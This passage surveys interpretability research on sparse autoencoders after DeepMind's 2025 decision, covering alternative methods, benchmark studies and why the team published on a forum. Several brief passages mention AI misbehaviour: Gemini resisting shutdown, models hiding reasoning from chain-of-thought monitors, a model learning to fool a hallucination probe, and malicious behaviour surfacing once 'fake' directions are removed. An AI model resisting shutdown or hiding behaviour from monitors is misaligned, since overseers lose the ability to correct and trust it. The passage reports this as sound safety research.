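In July 2026, Shah and Farquhar summarised the SAE work more bluntly than the team's earlier posts had. The team had tried SAEs on various downstream tasks, found "primarily negative results", and moved most of its effort elsewhere.

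Some of that effort went into probes, the baseline that SAEs were supposed to beat in the March 2025 experiment. The team helped build probes into the systems that protect Gemini against misuse, which was complicated because the change affected many parts of Google's infrastructure.

Much of the team's other recent work depends on being able to read a model's chain of thought. Shah and Farquhar describe preparing for models whose chain of thought isn't readable as a key goal of the team's interpretability research. Such models might do more of their reasoning in activations that never become text. Researchers could then no longer rely on reading the chain of thought, the simple method used to explain Gemini's resistance to shutdown, and would more often need tools that interpret activations directly.

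## How the wider field changed its use of SAEs

Research on SAEs continued outside DeepMind after March 2025, though often with narrower claims. It is hard to say how much the team's decision contributed to the narrowing, because much of the evidence that persuaded the team was public and other groups could judge it for themselves.

The clearest documented link between the decision and later work is *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025), which cites the decision as an example of the pessimism that followed two negative studies, AxBench and one by Kantamneni and colleagues. Peng, Movva and colleagues wrote the paper partly to explain why those studies should not put people off SAEs. They present the decision as a reaction to the two studies, but the DeepMind team had also cited its own experiment and several other results.

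Other researchers have raised similar doubts about SAEs. *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026), a research plan from Oxford, notes that some SAE latents are neither readable nor useful, and gives this as one reason to consider methods for questioning and editing models in ordinary language. It cites Chris Olah of Anthropic for this point, not the DeepMind team.

The December 2025 post, in which Google DeepMind called on researchers in industry and academia to join its pragmatic approach, had a more visible effect on debate. Within weeks, *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) described a debate between pragmatic and ambitious interpretability and named Neel Nanda's post and an essay by Leo Gao as the two positions it was answering.

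The evidence on how many people changed direction is much weaker. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers work in this area, and lists the December post among its main outputs. But a single estimate cannot show a change over time, and these researchers have not necessarily stopped using SAEs, since the category includes Anthropic's hidden-goal experiment, which used SAEs among other tools. Two of the main machine-learning conferences, ICLR and ICML, accepted papers about SAEs in 2026.

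### Matryoshka SAEs and the missing general latent

Dates alone are poor evidence of influence, as the work on Matryoshka SAEs shows. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues published the main results of *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) in the same month as the DeepMind team's decision, so they were not responding to it. Nanda co-authored both the paper and the DeepMind post, but the paper's conclusion is much more hopeful. It argues that the defects of large SAEs come from short-sighted training objectives and that simple changes can fix them.

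The defect they most wanted to fix was feature absorption, which leaves gaps in general latents. A larger dictionary makes this worse, because it has room for more specific latents. Bussmann and colleagues therefore put the latents in a fixed order and trained several SAEs at once, each nested inside the next. If the nested sizes form the set 𝓜, and x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents only, the main part of the loss is

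$$\mathcal{L}(x)=\sum_{m\in\mathcal{M}}\|x-\hat{x}_m\|_2^2$$

An invented example shows how this discourages absorption. Suppose the model represents "starts with S" as (1, 0) and adds (0, 1) for the word "short", giving an activation of (1, 1). An ordinary SAE can reconstruct this with two latents, one for each part, or with a single "short" latent along (1, 1). Both have zero error, but the sparsity penalty favours the single latent because fewer latents are active.

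Now suppose a Matryoshka SAE has a small inner SAE that contains only the general latent. The squared errors on "short" are:

| Latents active on "short" | Inner SAE | Full SAE | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The general latent and one for the rest of "short" | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Only a "short" latent that has absorbed the general one | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The general latent has the same strength in every reconstruction, so turning it off in the full SAE also turns it off in the inner SAE, which makes the inner SAE's reconstruction worse.

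Bussmann and colleagues tested the method on Gemma 2 2B with 65,536 latents and five nested sizes, the smallest of which had 2,048. With 40 latents active on an average token, they compared it with BatchTopK, a version of TopK that lets the number of active latents vary between tokens:

| | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate on the first-letter task | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 1 | 3 |
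| Variance in the activations explained | 70% | 72% |

The nested SAEs took about 50% longer to train, but most of their benchmark scores held steady or improved as the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, while the scores of other designs often got worse. Researchers who judged SAEs only by sparsity and reconstruction would have rejected the nested design, because it does slightly worse on that trade-off.

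The test for removing spurious patterns was one of the benchmarks on which Matryoshka SAEs did best, but Chanin later found its rankings unreliable. The drop in absorption is stronger evidence, because the researchers tested directly for the failure that the new loss was meant to prevent. Still, they compared SAEs with other SAEs, so the results don't show whether a Matryoshka SAE would beat a linear probe.

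*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that even in the nested design, latents can still be redundant, mix several concepts or be hard to interpret, and that a second training run may not learn the same ones.

### Anthropic's attribution graphs

Anthropic's researchers wanted to follow a computation through the model, which requires more than a list of the concepts active at one layer. Their main tool in 2025 was the cross-layer transcoder. An ordinary transcoder approximates the output of a single component of the model. In a cross-layer transcoder, a latent reads from one layer and can contribute to the predicted outputs of that layer and all later ones. A single latent can therefore replace ten near-copies when a concept persists through ten layers.

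The latents become the nodes of an attribution graph, a diagram of how the model produced one output. An arrow between two latents shows how much the first contributed to the second. For example, if a latent fires at strength 2, and each unit of strength adds 0.3 to the input of a later latent, the arrow has a weight of 0.6. Researchers remove the weak arrows and follow the rest from the prompt to the answer.

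Peng and colleagues describe two results that Lindsey and colleagues obtained in this way. In the first, a model wrote a couplet with lines ending in "grab it" and "rabbit". Latents for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were already active at the end of the first line, which suggests that the model planned a rhyme before starting the second. Lindsey and colleagues confirmed this by intervening on the model. In the second, the model added 36 and 59 by combining a latent for sums of roughly 40 and 50 with another for a final digit of 5.

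Researchers would have struggled to guess either mechanism in advance and train a probe for it. The rhyming result also depended on a precise latent. If the "rabbit" latent had fired on all animals, its activity would have been weak evidence of whether the model had chosen its rhyme.

This research appeared while people were still arguing about the March 2025 post and was not a reply to it. It also doesn't directly contradict the post, because the DeepMind team had compared SAEs with probes on a classification task, not on explaining a single output. But the team was also pessimistic about transcoders, and Anthropic's examples are among the best evidence that sparse latents can reveal something new about a model. Two examples cannot show how often the method succeeds, though, and the graph has no readable node for whatever the transcoder fails to reconstruct.

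### Reading activations with the model's own vocabulary

One of Anthropic's largest interpretability papers, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, used a different method from SAEs. It looks for concepts that a model could put into words, whether or not it does so. Anthropic introduced the work to general readers on 6 July 2026 in *A global workspace in language models*. The idea came from a neuroscience theory about which information in the brain is available for report and reasoning, not from a complaint about SAEs.

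The method, the Jacobian lens, starts by asking how a small change to the activation at one layer would change the model's final layer, at the same token and at later ones. The researchers averaged this effect over 1,000 prompts, which gave one matrix J for each layer. Multiplying by W, the matrix that the model itself uses to turn its final activations into scores for words, then gives

$$\text{scores}(h)=W\,\text{norm}(J\,h)$$

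where h is the activation and norm is the model's usual rescaling. The highest-scoring tokens describe what the activation tends to make the model say, now or later. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" had the highest score across a range of layers.

Each row of WJ is a direction that corresponds to one token, so the rows form a dictionary. To find the active concepts, the researchers approximate an activation as a sum of a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. They do this with gradient pursuit, the algorithm Lewis Smith had used on SAE dictionaries in 2024. The decomposition has the same form as an SAE's, but the researchers don't have to work out what each direction means after training, because it already corresponds to a token.

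This dictionary would be a very poor SAE by the usual measure, because the chosen directions explain at most 10% of the variance in the activations beyond what random directions would. Yet that small part seems to control what the model reports. In one experiment, the researchers asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They split the model's representations of various items into a part inside this dictionary, with 6–7% of the variance, and the remainder. Swapping one item for another using the small part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they used the remainder, rescaled to the same size.

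This is a much more severe form of the DeepMind team's problem with reconstruction error. An SAE could reproduce more than 90% of an activation's variance and still miss most of what the model can report about a concept. It could also capture that information while explaining very little of the variance.

SAEs had a supporting role in the paper. The researchers found that only a small fraction of SAE latents point in directions that the Jacobian lens also picks out. The others mostly represented grammar and similar routine text processing, so an SAE covers much that the lens leaves out. The lens also works poorly in the first third of the model, and its basic version handles only concepts that correspond to a single token.

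In alignment tests, the lens sometimes picked out "fake" or "fictional" in the activations, and removing these directions could bring out malicious behaviour that the model had not otherwise shown. This resembles the DeepMind team's lead example of pragmatic work, in which Lindsey's team had earlier used a simple steering vector on Sonnet 4.5.

### Goodfire and the training process

Goodfire kept using SAEs, but for a purpose none of the earlier comparisons had covered. Its *Intentionally designing the future of AI* proposes using interpretability to choose what a model learns from each training example.

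The essay illustrates this with a model trained on correct arithmetic written in pirate language. The model gets better at arithmetic, but it also learns to talk like a pirate. To separate the two, Goodfire looks at the gradient, the direction in which training would push the activations. For a text of T tokens, it gives each SAE latent the score

$$a_j=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_j(x_t)\,(d_j\cdot g_t)$$

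where f_j(x_t) is the latent's strength on token t, d_j is its direction and g_t is the gradient there. A latent scores highly if it is active and training would push along its direction. The scores also brought up effects that few people would have thought to check, such as a push towards phrases beginning with "So".

Someone could then ask for the arithmetic without the pirate talk. Deleting the pirate directions from the gradient is the obvious method, but it fails because the model learns another way to represent the style. Goodfire says other algorithms can make the selection, though it does not demonstrate one on this example in the essay. Goodfire also concedes that ordinary methods could solve the pirate problem, for instance by generating arithmetic solutions in plain English.

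In the essay's more practical result, Goodfire used a probe for hallucinations to set a model's rewards during training. It ran the probe on a frozen copy of the model so that the model being trained could not easily learn to fool it. Goodfire reports that hallucinations fell and that the probe still worked on the trained model. So far, SAEs have helped the company more to see what training does than to change it, which fits the wider pattern of results.

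Goodfire does not consider SAEs sufficient for its plans. In the essay, it names two major gaps, which are the curved structures that SAEs handle badly and the lack of good methods for interpreting weights and gradients. It proposes to judge interpretability by whether it makes training produce the intended result. This is similar to the DeepMind team's use of proxy tasks, but the similarity is not evidence that one company took the idea from the other.

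### Discovering concepts and acting on them

Peng and colleagues explain why SAEs might be better at discovering unknown concepts than at acting on known ones. Researchers have many other ways to detect or change a concept they already know. Those methods are less useful when researchers don't yet know which concept they are looking for, and an SAE's long list of candidates then helps them find it.

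Peng and colleagues' main example is a method for generating hypotheses about texts. A researcher might have thousands of news headlines and the number of clicks each received, and want to know what makes people click. The method trains an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, selects the latents that best predict clicks, and has a language model describe them. They report that it produced a larger number of statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model, topic modelling or counting phrases, and that human raters found its hypotheses more helpful.

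Discovery can also work with unreliable latents. Suppose 100 of 1,000 headlines are about protests, and a latent fires on only 60 of them. A detector built on that latent misses 40 headlines. But a researcher who reads the 60 can recognise the theme, have all 1,000 headlines labelled for it, and use all 100 to test whether protests attract clicks. The latent's mistakes don't affect that test. However, nobody will test a hypothesis if the SAE has no latent that points to it.

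Researchers have used the same approach to compare models and inspect training data. One study of human preference data found that people often preferred toxic replies and tended to reject replies that emphasised environmental sustainability. After the DeepMind team had stopped trying to improve SAEs for their own sake, its leader, Nanda, co-authored a paper on a toolkit for analysing data with them.

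The distinction is useful, but the evidence does not fit it neatly. Peng and colleagues proposed it after the results were in, and they describe only two successes in detail. SAEs have also faced strong competition in discovery from semantic search and from language models that compare two models' answers.

Peng and colleagues acknowledge growing evidence that SAEs can do well with known concepts, especially when cost matters. They cite Nguyen and colleagues' study of personal information, which the DeepMind team named as a partial exception. SAEs did less well in that study on English-only data, which is puzzling because the "living room" latent worked in English and failed in French. Whether an SAE helps on multilingual data may depend on which latents the classifier uses.

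### Do readable latents steer better?

To use SAEs to act on models, researchers need to know which SAEs and latents to choose. Many had assumed that more interpretable ones would work better. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* with 90 SAEs, covering three models, five designs and six levels of sparsity.

The researchers gave each SAE an auto-interpretability score for readability and a separate score for steering. To measure steering, they amplified latents while the model followed ordinary instructions, and a language model gave each reply three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, so a reply that gets zero on any of them scores zero overall.

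They then compared all 4,005 pairs of SAEs and counted how often the more readable SAE was also better for steering. They measured this with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the two rankings always agree and 0 if they are unrelated. It was 0.298, which means that, ignoring ties, the more readable SAE was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs.

The relationship was strongest among the sparsest SAEs:

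| Approximate L0 | Kendall's τ | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.54 | 0.16 to 0.87 |
| 80 | 0.35 | 0.00 to 0.63 |
| 160 | 0.18 | −0.25 to 0.55 |
| 320 | 0.18 | −0.16 to 0.52 |
| 520 | −0.22 | −0.59 to 0.16 |
| 820 | −0.05 | −0.44 to 0.38 |

Each row covers only 15 SAEs, and the wide intervals mean that the apparent reversal at an L0 of 520 could be chance.

Wang and colleagues suspected that many latents have little effect on the model's output, so they selected latents by how much amplifying them changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. This improved the steering score by 52.52% over the best existing way of selecting latents by their effect on the output. Among the selected latents, a latent's readability was no longer related to how well it steered the model.

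Poor selection of latents may therefore explain part of SAEs' poor results in AxBench. But the 52.52% improvement is over another way of choosing SAE latents, so it does not show that SAEs beat prompting or fine-tuning. The study also weakens the case for changes to SAEs that are supported only by readability scores, such as DeepMind's quadratic-frequency penalty.

### One direction that dominates the scores

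Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found a problem with two other common measures: how much of the activations an SAE explains and how much damage deleting a latent does. Some language models produce enormous values in a few entries of their activation vectors, mostly on a few tokens such as the first. As a result, a single direction accounted for between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in activations in the middle layers of the ten models they studied.

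An SAE can explain nearly all the variance by reconstructing that direction and little else. If 99% of the variance lies along it, an SAE that reconstructs it exactly but misses 30% of the remaining variance still explains 99.7% of the total. The SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained on Qwen 2.5 7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained.

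The second problem is that the most important latents, which a researcher would most want to study, were the least likely to reappear when an SAE was retrained. They trained several SAEs on the same data from different random starts, and ranked each SAE's latents by how much the model's predictions worsened without them. A latent counted as matched if another run contained one with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important latents had no match, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random.

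A two-dimensional example shows the cause. Suppose the dominant direction is (1, 0). One latent can reproduce it, but so can two latents with directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), each at strength 0.625, because their second entries cancel. There are infinitely many such pairs, and different training runs produce different ones. Deleting the first of the pair leaves (0.5, −0.375), which keeps only half of the dominant direction and adds an unwanted second entry. In four of the models, Delisle and Tan found that this loss of cancellation could account for nearly all of the damage, so a latent can seem important even if it doesn't represent anything in particular.

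TopK training doesn't favor the single latent over the pair, since either solution fits within the allowed number of active latents. The older L1 penalty does, because the single latent has a total strength of 1 and the pair has 1.25. When Delisle and Tan added such a penalty to their GPT-2 SAEs, the share of top latents that matched across runs rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no change in sparsity or reconstruction. DeepMind and others had moved away from the L1 penalty because it causes shrinkage, but the usual scores did not measure its benefit to consistency across runs.

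Their other remedy is to remove the dominant direction before training and add it back afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the matching rate for the top 50 from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. It reduced the reconstruction error outside the dominant direction by 33.9% in Qwen, but by less than 5% in the other models they tested.

This flaw is unlikely to explain the DeepMind team's negative result, because the team used Gemma 2 9B, where the dominant direction was weakest and about 90% of the top latents in TopK SAEs matched across runs. In Gemma Scope 2, however, the unexplained share of variance outside the dominant direction is about 2.1 times the overall unexplained share.

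Even after the correction, only 44% to 68% of all latents matched between runs. Delisle and Tan cite a 2026 study by Gerasimov and colleagues, which found that separate runs often find different latents but cover much the same part of the activation space, and that the stable latents carry most of the useful signal. That may be good enough for someone looking for hypotheses, but the mismatch between runs is a serious problem for anyone who hoped that an SAE would find a single definitive list of a model's concepts.

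### Leo Gao's case for full understanding

The most prominent defence of the original ambition is *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, published on 5 December 2025, in which Leo Gao of OpenAI argues that researchers should still try to understand neural networks completely. His argument does not depend on SAEs finding such a list.

He gives two reasons. The first is that full understanding would make it much easier to tell apart explanations that predict the same outward behaviour, for example when a model might be scheming. He compares this to fixing software with a debugger instead of printing out a few values at a time. The second is that understanding should last longer than a practical fix, because people who know why a safety method works have a better chance of knowing when a new kind of model will break it.

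Gao agrees with the DeepMind team that research needs regular feedback, but he thinks ambitious work can get it without practical tasks. Researchers could replace a model's activations with those predicted from written explanations and measure how much worse the model performs. They could also delete everything outside a circuit, the set of parts thought to carry out a behaviour, and check whether the behaviour remains. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests that Gao and others can devise, so researchers have to start with weaker tests and make them stricter.

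Gao's evidence of progress comes from OpenAI's work on circuit sparsity, which trains new models with very few connections between their parts. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behaviour of an ordinary model with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, for a total of over 1,500 channels. Gao says his team can explain behaviours of similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. He admits the comparison is imperfect because his team built its models to be easy to interpret, but he expects the techniques could be extended to existing models. He mentions SAEs only in passing, as one possible way to get the same kind of sparsity without training a new model.

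A commenter doubted that the goal was coherent, because no person can hold all the detail of a large AI system in mind. Looking up only the relevant parts wouldn't solve this, the commenter argued, because a complete answer also has to rule out hidden structure everywhere else. If the goal was only an explanation more reliable than the alternatives, the commenter saw little reason to call it ambitious instead of pragmatic. The commenter still wanted most of this research to continue, and thought much of it was more likely than other approaches to apply to future systems.

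Another commenter defended ambitious work, arguing that pragmatic methods are limited. Many of them find a signal of bad behaviour and then select or train models to reduce that signal, which favours models that hide it. If researchers knew what caused the behaviour, they could correct the cause. Goodfire's hallucination probe is a small counterexample because it kept working after the model was trained against it, but hallucinating differs from deliberately hiding something. The commenter judged research agendas by whether ten years of work, perhaps much of it done by AI, could produce useful results.

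## Why these findings appeared as forum posts

The Google DeepMind team gave only brief reasons for publishing its SAE results on a forum. It described the April 2024 notes as work that might interest other researchers but did not yet meet the team's "bar for a paper". It asked readers to treat each note like an idea a colleague shares at a lab meeting, not polished research on which the team would stake its reputation. The team modeled the notes on the monthly updates from Anthropic's interpretability team, and hoped to develop the more promising notes into papers later.

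In March 2025, Smith and colleagues wrote that they had not considered their material "a good fit" for a paper, though they did not say it was below standard. Most of it came from a single project on whether SAEs were useful, but the topics ranged from jailbreaks to a new sparsity penalty, so there was no central claim for a paper to present.

These are the only reasons the team gave for the posts as a whole. Other explanations are possible, but most of them are inferences.

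### The cost of finishing

The team also reported successes on the forum. Those in the April 2024 update included steering with the "anger" latent and reconstructing activations with gradient pursuit. In the same update, the team announced a forthcoming paper on a new SAE design, which became the Gated SAE paper.

That paper's tests were far more thorough than those behind the anger result, which depended on counting words from a list. The team therefore seems to have sorted its work by how complete it was, not by whether the result was positive. Team members returned to some of the topics, such as steering vectors, in later papers.

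By March 2025, finishing the work would have meant spending more time on a direction the team was leaving. The team said it would probably have checked the new frequency penalty further if it had continued with SAEs, but "thought it better to release it than not". It had not combined the penalty with Matryoshka training or with the ideas in Anthropic's January 2025 update.

The same reason plausibly applied to the harmful-intent experiment, though this is an inference. A conference would probably have asked for the larger probing dataset that Smith and colleagues thought they might need. NeurIPS (2026), one of the largest machine-learning conferences, tells reviewers in its *Main Track Handbook* to consider whether a submission is complete or still in progress.

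### The preference for positive results

Many machine-learning researchers believe that their field undervalues negative results. Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024) make this argument in *Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning*, a position paper at ICML. They define a negative result as a failure to show that a method predicts significantly better than existing ones on a relevant set of problems. In their view, reviewers use predictive performance as an easy proxy for a paper's worth, so researchers avoid projects that are likely to fail and abandon those that do.

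If this is right, the published record can be badly misleading. Suppose researchers run 100 comparisons between SAEs and a baseline, and SAEs win 20. If they publish 80% of the wins but only 20% of the losses, the literature contains 16 wins and 16 losses, and SAEs seem to win half the time.

A bias toward publishing successes would strengthen the argument that Smith and colleagues made from the shortage of convincing successes, because few appeared in print even though the bias should have inflated their number. But Karl and colleagues also think the bias depends on the kind of failure. They say that papers on the failures of established methods arguably have a better standing than papers on new methods that don't beat existing ones. SAEs were an established method by 2025, so their failures may have been fairly easy to publish. The team's failed attempt to compress Tracr networks in 2024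 would have been harder to publish.

Karl and colleagues offer this as a judgement, without counting papers, and acknowledge that conferences had rejected some of their own work for lacking competitive results. *HARK Side of Deep Learning* (2019) likewise describes a "chronic allergy to negative results" in deep learning. It mentions evidence from other fields that authors contribute most to publication bias, but adds that they may be responding to what editors prefer. The DeepMind team reported no submission or rejection in either post, so if a preference for positive results affected these findings, it did so before any reviewer saw them.

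Some small failures may not be worth a paper. *Negative Results in Computer Vision* (2017) gives the example of a network that fails to learn because someone trained it for 10 rounds instead of 100. A few of the April 2024 results were similarly small, such as the effect of removing one bias from an SAE. Researchers with a similar set-up might want to know such a result soon, but it might not apply after the next change to the training code.

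Researchers have created outlets for larger negative results. Karl and colleagues list a NeurIPS workshop called I Can't Believe It's Not Better, a workshop on negative results in language processing, and an online journal that had published little in recent years. The 2023 NeurIPS workshop was about failures of foundation models (large general-purpose models, including language models), so the DeepMind team had at least one plausible venue besides the main conferences.

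*HARK Side of Deep Learning* proposes a different remedy, in which researchers submit a clear hypothesis and a plan to test it, and the journal or conference publishes the paper whatever the result. The harmful-intent experiment would have suited this well, because the team started with a clear prediction. Karl and colleagues note that registering experiments in advance has not caught on in machine learning, which they attribute partly to how fast the field moves.

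### A negative result that ICML accepted

The paper by Kantamneni and colleagues is the strongest evidence against a general refusal to publish such findings. They studied much the same question as the DeepMind experiment and got mostly negative results. The paper appeared at ICML in July 2025, and its abstract states the negative result openly. Rajamanoharan and Nanda were co-authors, so members of the DeepMind team knew that a paper on this subject was possible.

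One acceptance does not show that conferences treat positive and negative results equally. Kantamneni and colleagues tested 113 datasets, and a positive result might have been accepted with less evidence. Outsiders cannot easily measure any difference, because they rarely see the papers that conferences reject. At NeurIPS, for example, rejected papers become public only if their authors choose to release them.

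NeurIPS has since added negative results as a separate type of contribution for its 2026 conference (NeurIPS, 2026, *A choice of contribution types at NeurIPS 2026*). A paper's main contribution has to be "in understanding a negative result", and the bar for significance and originality is high. NeurIPS gives two examples. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a risk score cannot satisfy several definitions of fairness at once, and Zhang and colleagues showed that the usual explanations of why models work on new data did not explain why neural networks do.

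The harmful-intent experiment might not have met this standard, because Smith and colleagues had a clear negative result but could not tell which of their explanations for it were right. NeurIPS announced the new category more than a year after the post, so it cannot have affected their choice to publish on a forum.

### Speed and strategy

A forum post can appear on the day it is finished. Kantamneni and colleagues released their paper in February 2025 and presented it five months later. The DeepMind team did not say it chose a forum for speed, but it had reason to publish soon because it had decided to change direction and other groups were still investing in SAEs.

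But speed doesn't explain why the team wrote no paper afterwards. NeurIPS accepts work that is already public on personal websites or social media. Researchers who miss a conference deadline can also submit to journals that review papers throughout the year. *Announcing the NeurIPS 2026 Journal Track* (NeurIPS, 2026) lists 88 journal papers that researchers will also present at the conference. Kantamneni and Engels, who led the ICML study, posted early results on the forum, wrote the paper, and then explained on the forum what had changed.

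A better explanation is that the team wanted to announce a decision. It put its decision to deprioritise SAE research in the post's title, which shows that announcing it was part of the post's purpose. In an ordinary research paper, the conclusions have to stay close to the experiments, but this decision depended on other groups' results and on defects the team had not itself measured.

Conferences accept arguments about where a field should go, usually as position papers. NeurIPS's examples include a 2025 paper arguing that graph learning, a branch of machine learning that works on networks of connected items, will lose relevance because its benchmarks are poor. Peng, Movva and colleagues defended SAEs in a position paper. The DeepMind team could perhaps have written one arguing that the field should put less effort into SAEs. But the team only speculated that the field was over-invested,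 and its firmest statement was about its own plans. A forum post suits such a statement, though the team never gave this as its reason for choosing one.

### Publication rules at Google DeepMind

On 1 April 2025, shortly after the March post, the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. According to Investing.com's *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), the company had introduced a six-month embargo on certain papers and required researchers to get several approvals. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) adds that the newspaper cited seven current and former DeepMind scientists. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that, according to researchers, the company held back work including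 results showing weaker performance by Google's own models and research on weaknesses in OpenAI's.

The timing is only weak evidence that the team used the forum to avoid these rules. The team did not mention such rules in either post or in its replies to comments. It had already published informally in April 2024, about a year before the newspaper's report. Rajamanoharan and Nanda had also co-authored a formal paper with similar conclusions only weeks before the March 2025 post. However, MIT researchers led that study, and a paper led from inside the company might have faced more obstacles.

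The post contained unwelcome news about a Google product, since the SAEs that performed worse than linear probes included those the company had released as Gemma Scope. Any review the post went through did not keep that news from being published. It is also unclear whether a forum post needs fewer approvals than a paper. If it needs the same ones, posting would not have avoided the rules.

### The post and the paper compared

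The March 2025 post and the ICML paper show what each format allowed:

| | Forum post | Conference paper |
|---|---|---|
| Detection tasks | One, with disguised prompts | 113 |
| Models | Gemma 2 9B IT | Gemma 2 9B, with the main results repeated on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B |
| Baselines | Dense linear probes | Five kinds of classifier and an attention-style probe |
| Variations in the SAEs | Several ways of training on chat data | Eight designs |
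| Code | No release announced | Public |
| Peer review | No | Yes |
| Announces new research priorities | Yes | No |

The paper is much better evidence of how often SAE probes help. Smith and colleagues studied a single task more closely and could include advice on training chat SAEs, which would have been a digression in the paper.

The extra effort of preparing a paper can improve a result before any outside review. Kantamneni and Engels withdrew the favourable conclusion of their early forum post while preparing their paper. Conference reviewers did not prompt this change, since the conclusion was already negative when the paper first appeared in February.

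The two works reached readers in different ways. By mid-2026, Google DeepMind's collection of posts listed the March 2025 post with 117 points, the forum's measure of readers' votes, and 15 comments. The ICML paper is permanently listed in the conference proceedings with a ready-made citation, which makes it easy for academics to find and cite. Peng, Movva and colleagues cited both works but did not discuss the DeepMind experiment as evidence in its own right. This is only one case, and citation counts are a poor measure of influence.

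### What the format made possible

Within days of the post, Marks and McGrath, who were among the people best placed to dispute it, had challenged the team on X. Marks changed his emphasis after reading Rajamanoharan's reply, writing that he had not kept track of how many people valued SAEs as a step towards a complete inventory of a model's concepts.

Conference review is less open. NeurIPS reviewers are anonymous and must keep submissions confidential. Authors can reply to them but cannot submit a revised paper during the discussion. The reviews become public only after the decision, and an outsider such as McGrath would not take part in them.

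A LessWrong curator also selected the post for wider promotion, praising it for reporting negative results and explaining the team's resulting change of direction. The curator thought the team had judged the size of that change well. The audio series *LessWrong (Curated & Popular)* then released a narration. The post therefore gained readers partly because it explained the decision to change direction, which would have been difficult to fit into a research paper.

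The format also let the team share results too minor for a paper. For example, a reader who knows that the variations on chat fine-tuning made no clear difference can start with the simplest version. Karl and colleagues likewise warn that when failures go unpublished, researchers across the field waste expensive computing power on ideas that others have already tried.

### What it left out

The post shows signs of haste. The team left a "TODO" note where it meant to refer readers to a description of the chat data used to train its new SAEs, and another in place of a link to an appendix. It also explains twice, in nearly the same words, how it scored latents. One commenter found an error in a caption, and another wrote only "Wu et al?", apparently asking which paper the team meant.

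Other gaps make the results harder to check. The sparse probes' scores appear only in plots, and the table of losses from using SAE reconstructions does not give a unit. Part of the out-of-distribution test came from an internal collection of chats, so outsiders cannot rebuild the test exactly, even though the model and the original SAEs are public. NeurIPS asks authors to provide enough information for others to reproduce their results, though a conference would not necessarily have required the team to release all its data.

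Readers' comments did not fill these gaps. Most discussed what the results meant, and a few promoted the commenters' own projects. Nobody in the thread asked for the missing scores or code. Commenters were good at finding objections to the team's reasoning, but they did not replace a reviewer whose job is to check whether the experiment can be repeated.

Informal work can also be left out of records of a company's research. One survey of AI companies' safety research counted Anthropic's informal *Circuits Updates* but not DeepMind's April 2024 update, which a DeepMind researcher considered of comparable standard. The survey's organisers searched paper titles for keywords and followed links to papers on the companies' websites. They let each company decide what counted as a paper, and Anthropic listed its updates as papers on its website.

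The survey also missed the team's formal papers on Gated and JumpReLU SAEs, so publication on the forum does not fully explain the omission. The papers' titles did not match the survey's keywords, and the organisers did not find them through the company's website. The count therefore partly reflects how companies label and advertise their research. The organisers acknowledged this limitation but declined to add the papers, because making exceptions for one company would have made the comparison inconsistent.

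Readers can miss a useful result even when it is formally published. A commenter on the March 2025 post recalled 2023 tests in which steering vectors made from average activations worked well. These results appeared in the formal literature only as one figure in a larger paper, *Representation Engineering*, and the commenter thought in hindsight that they might have deserved their own paper.

More attention to the 2023 tests could have given the DeepMind team a stronger baseline for its April 2024 steering experiments. Those tests also had their own LessWrong post, so posting a result there did not guarantee that the people who needed it would notice.
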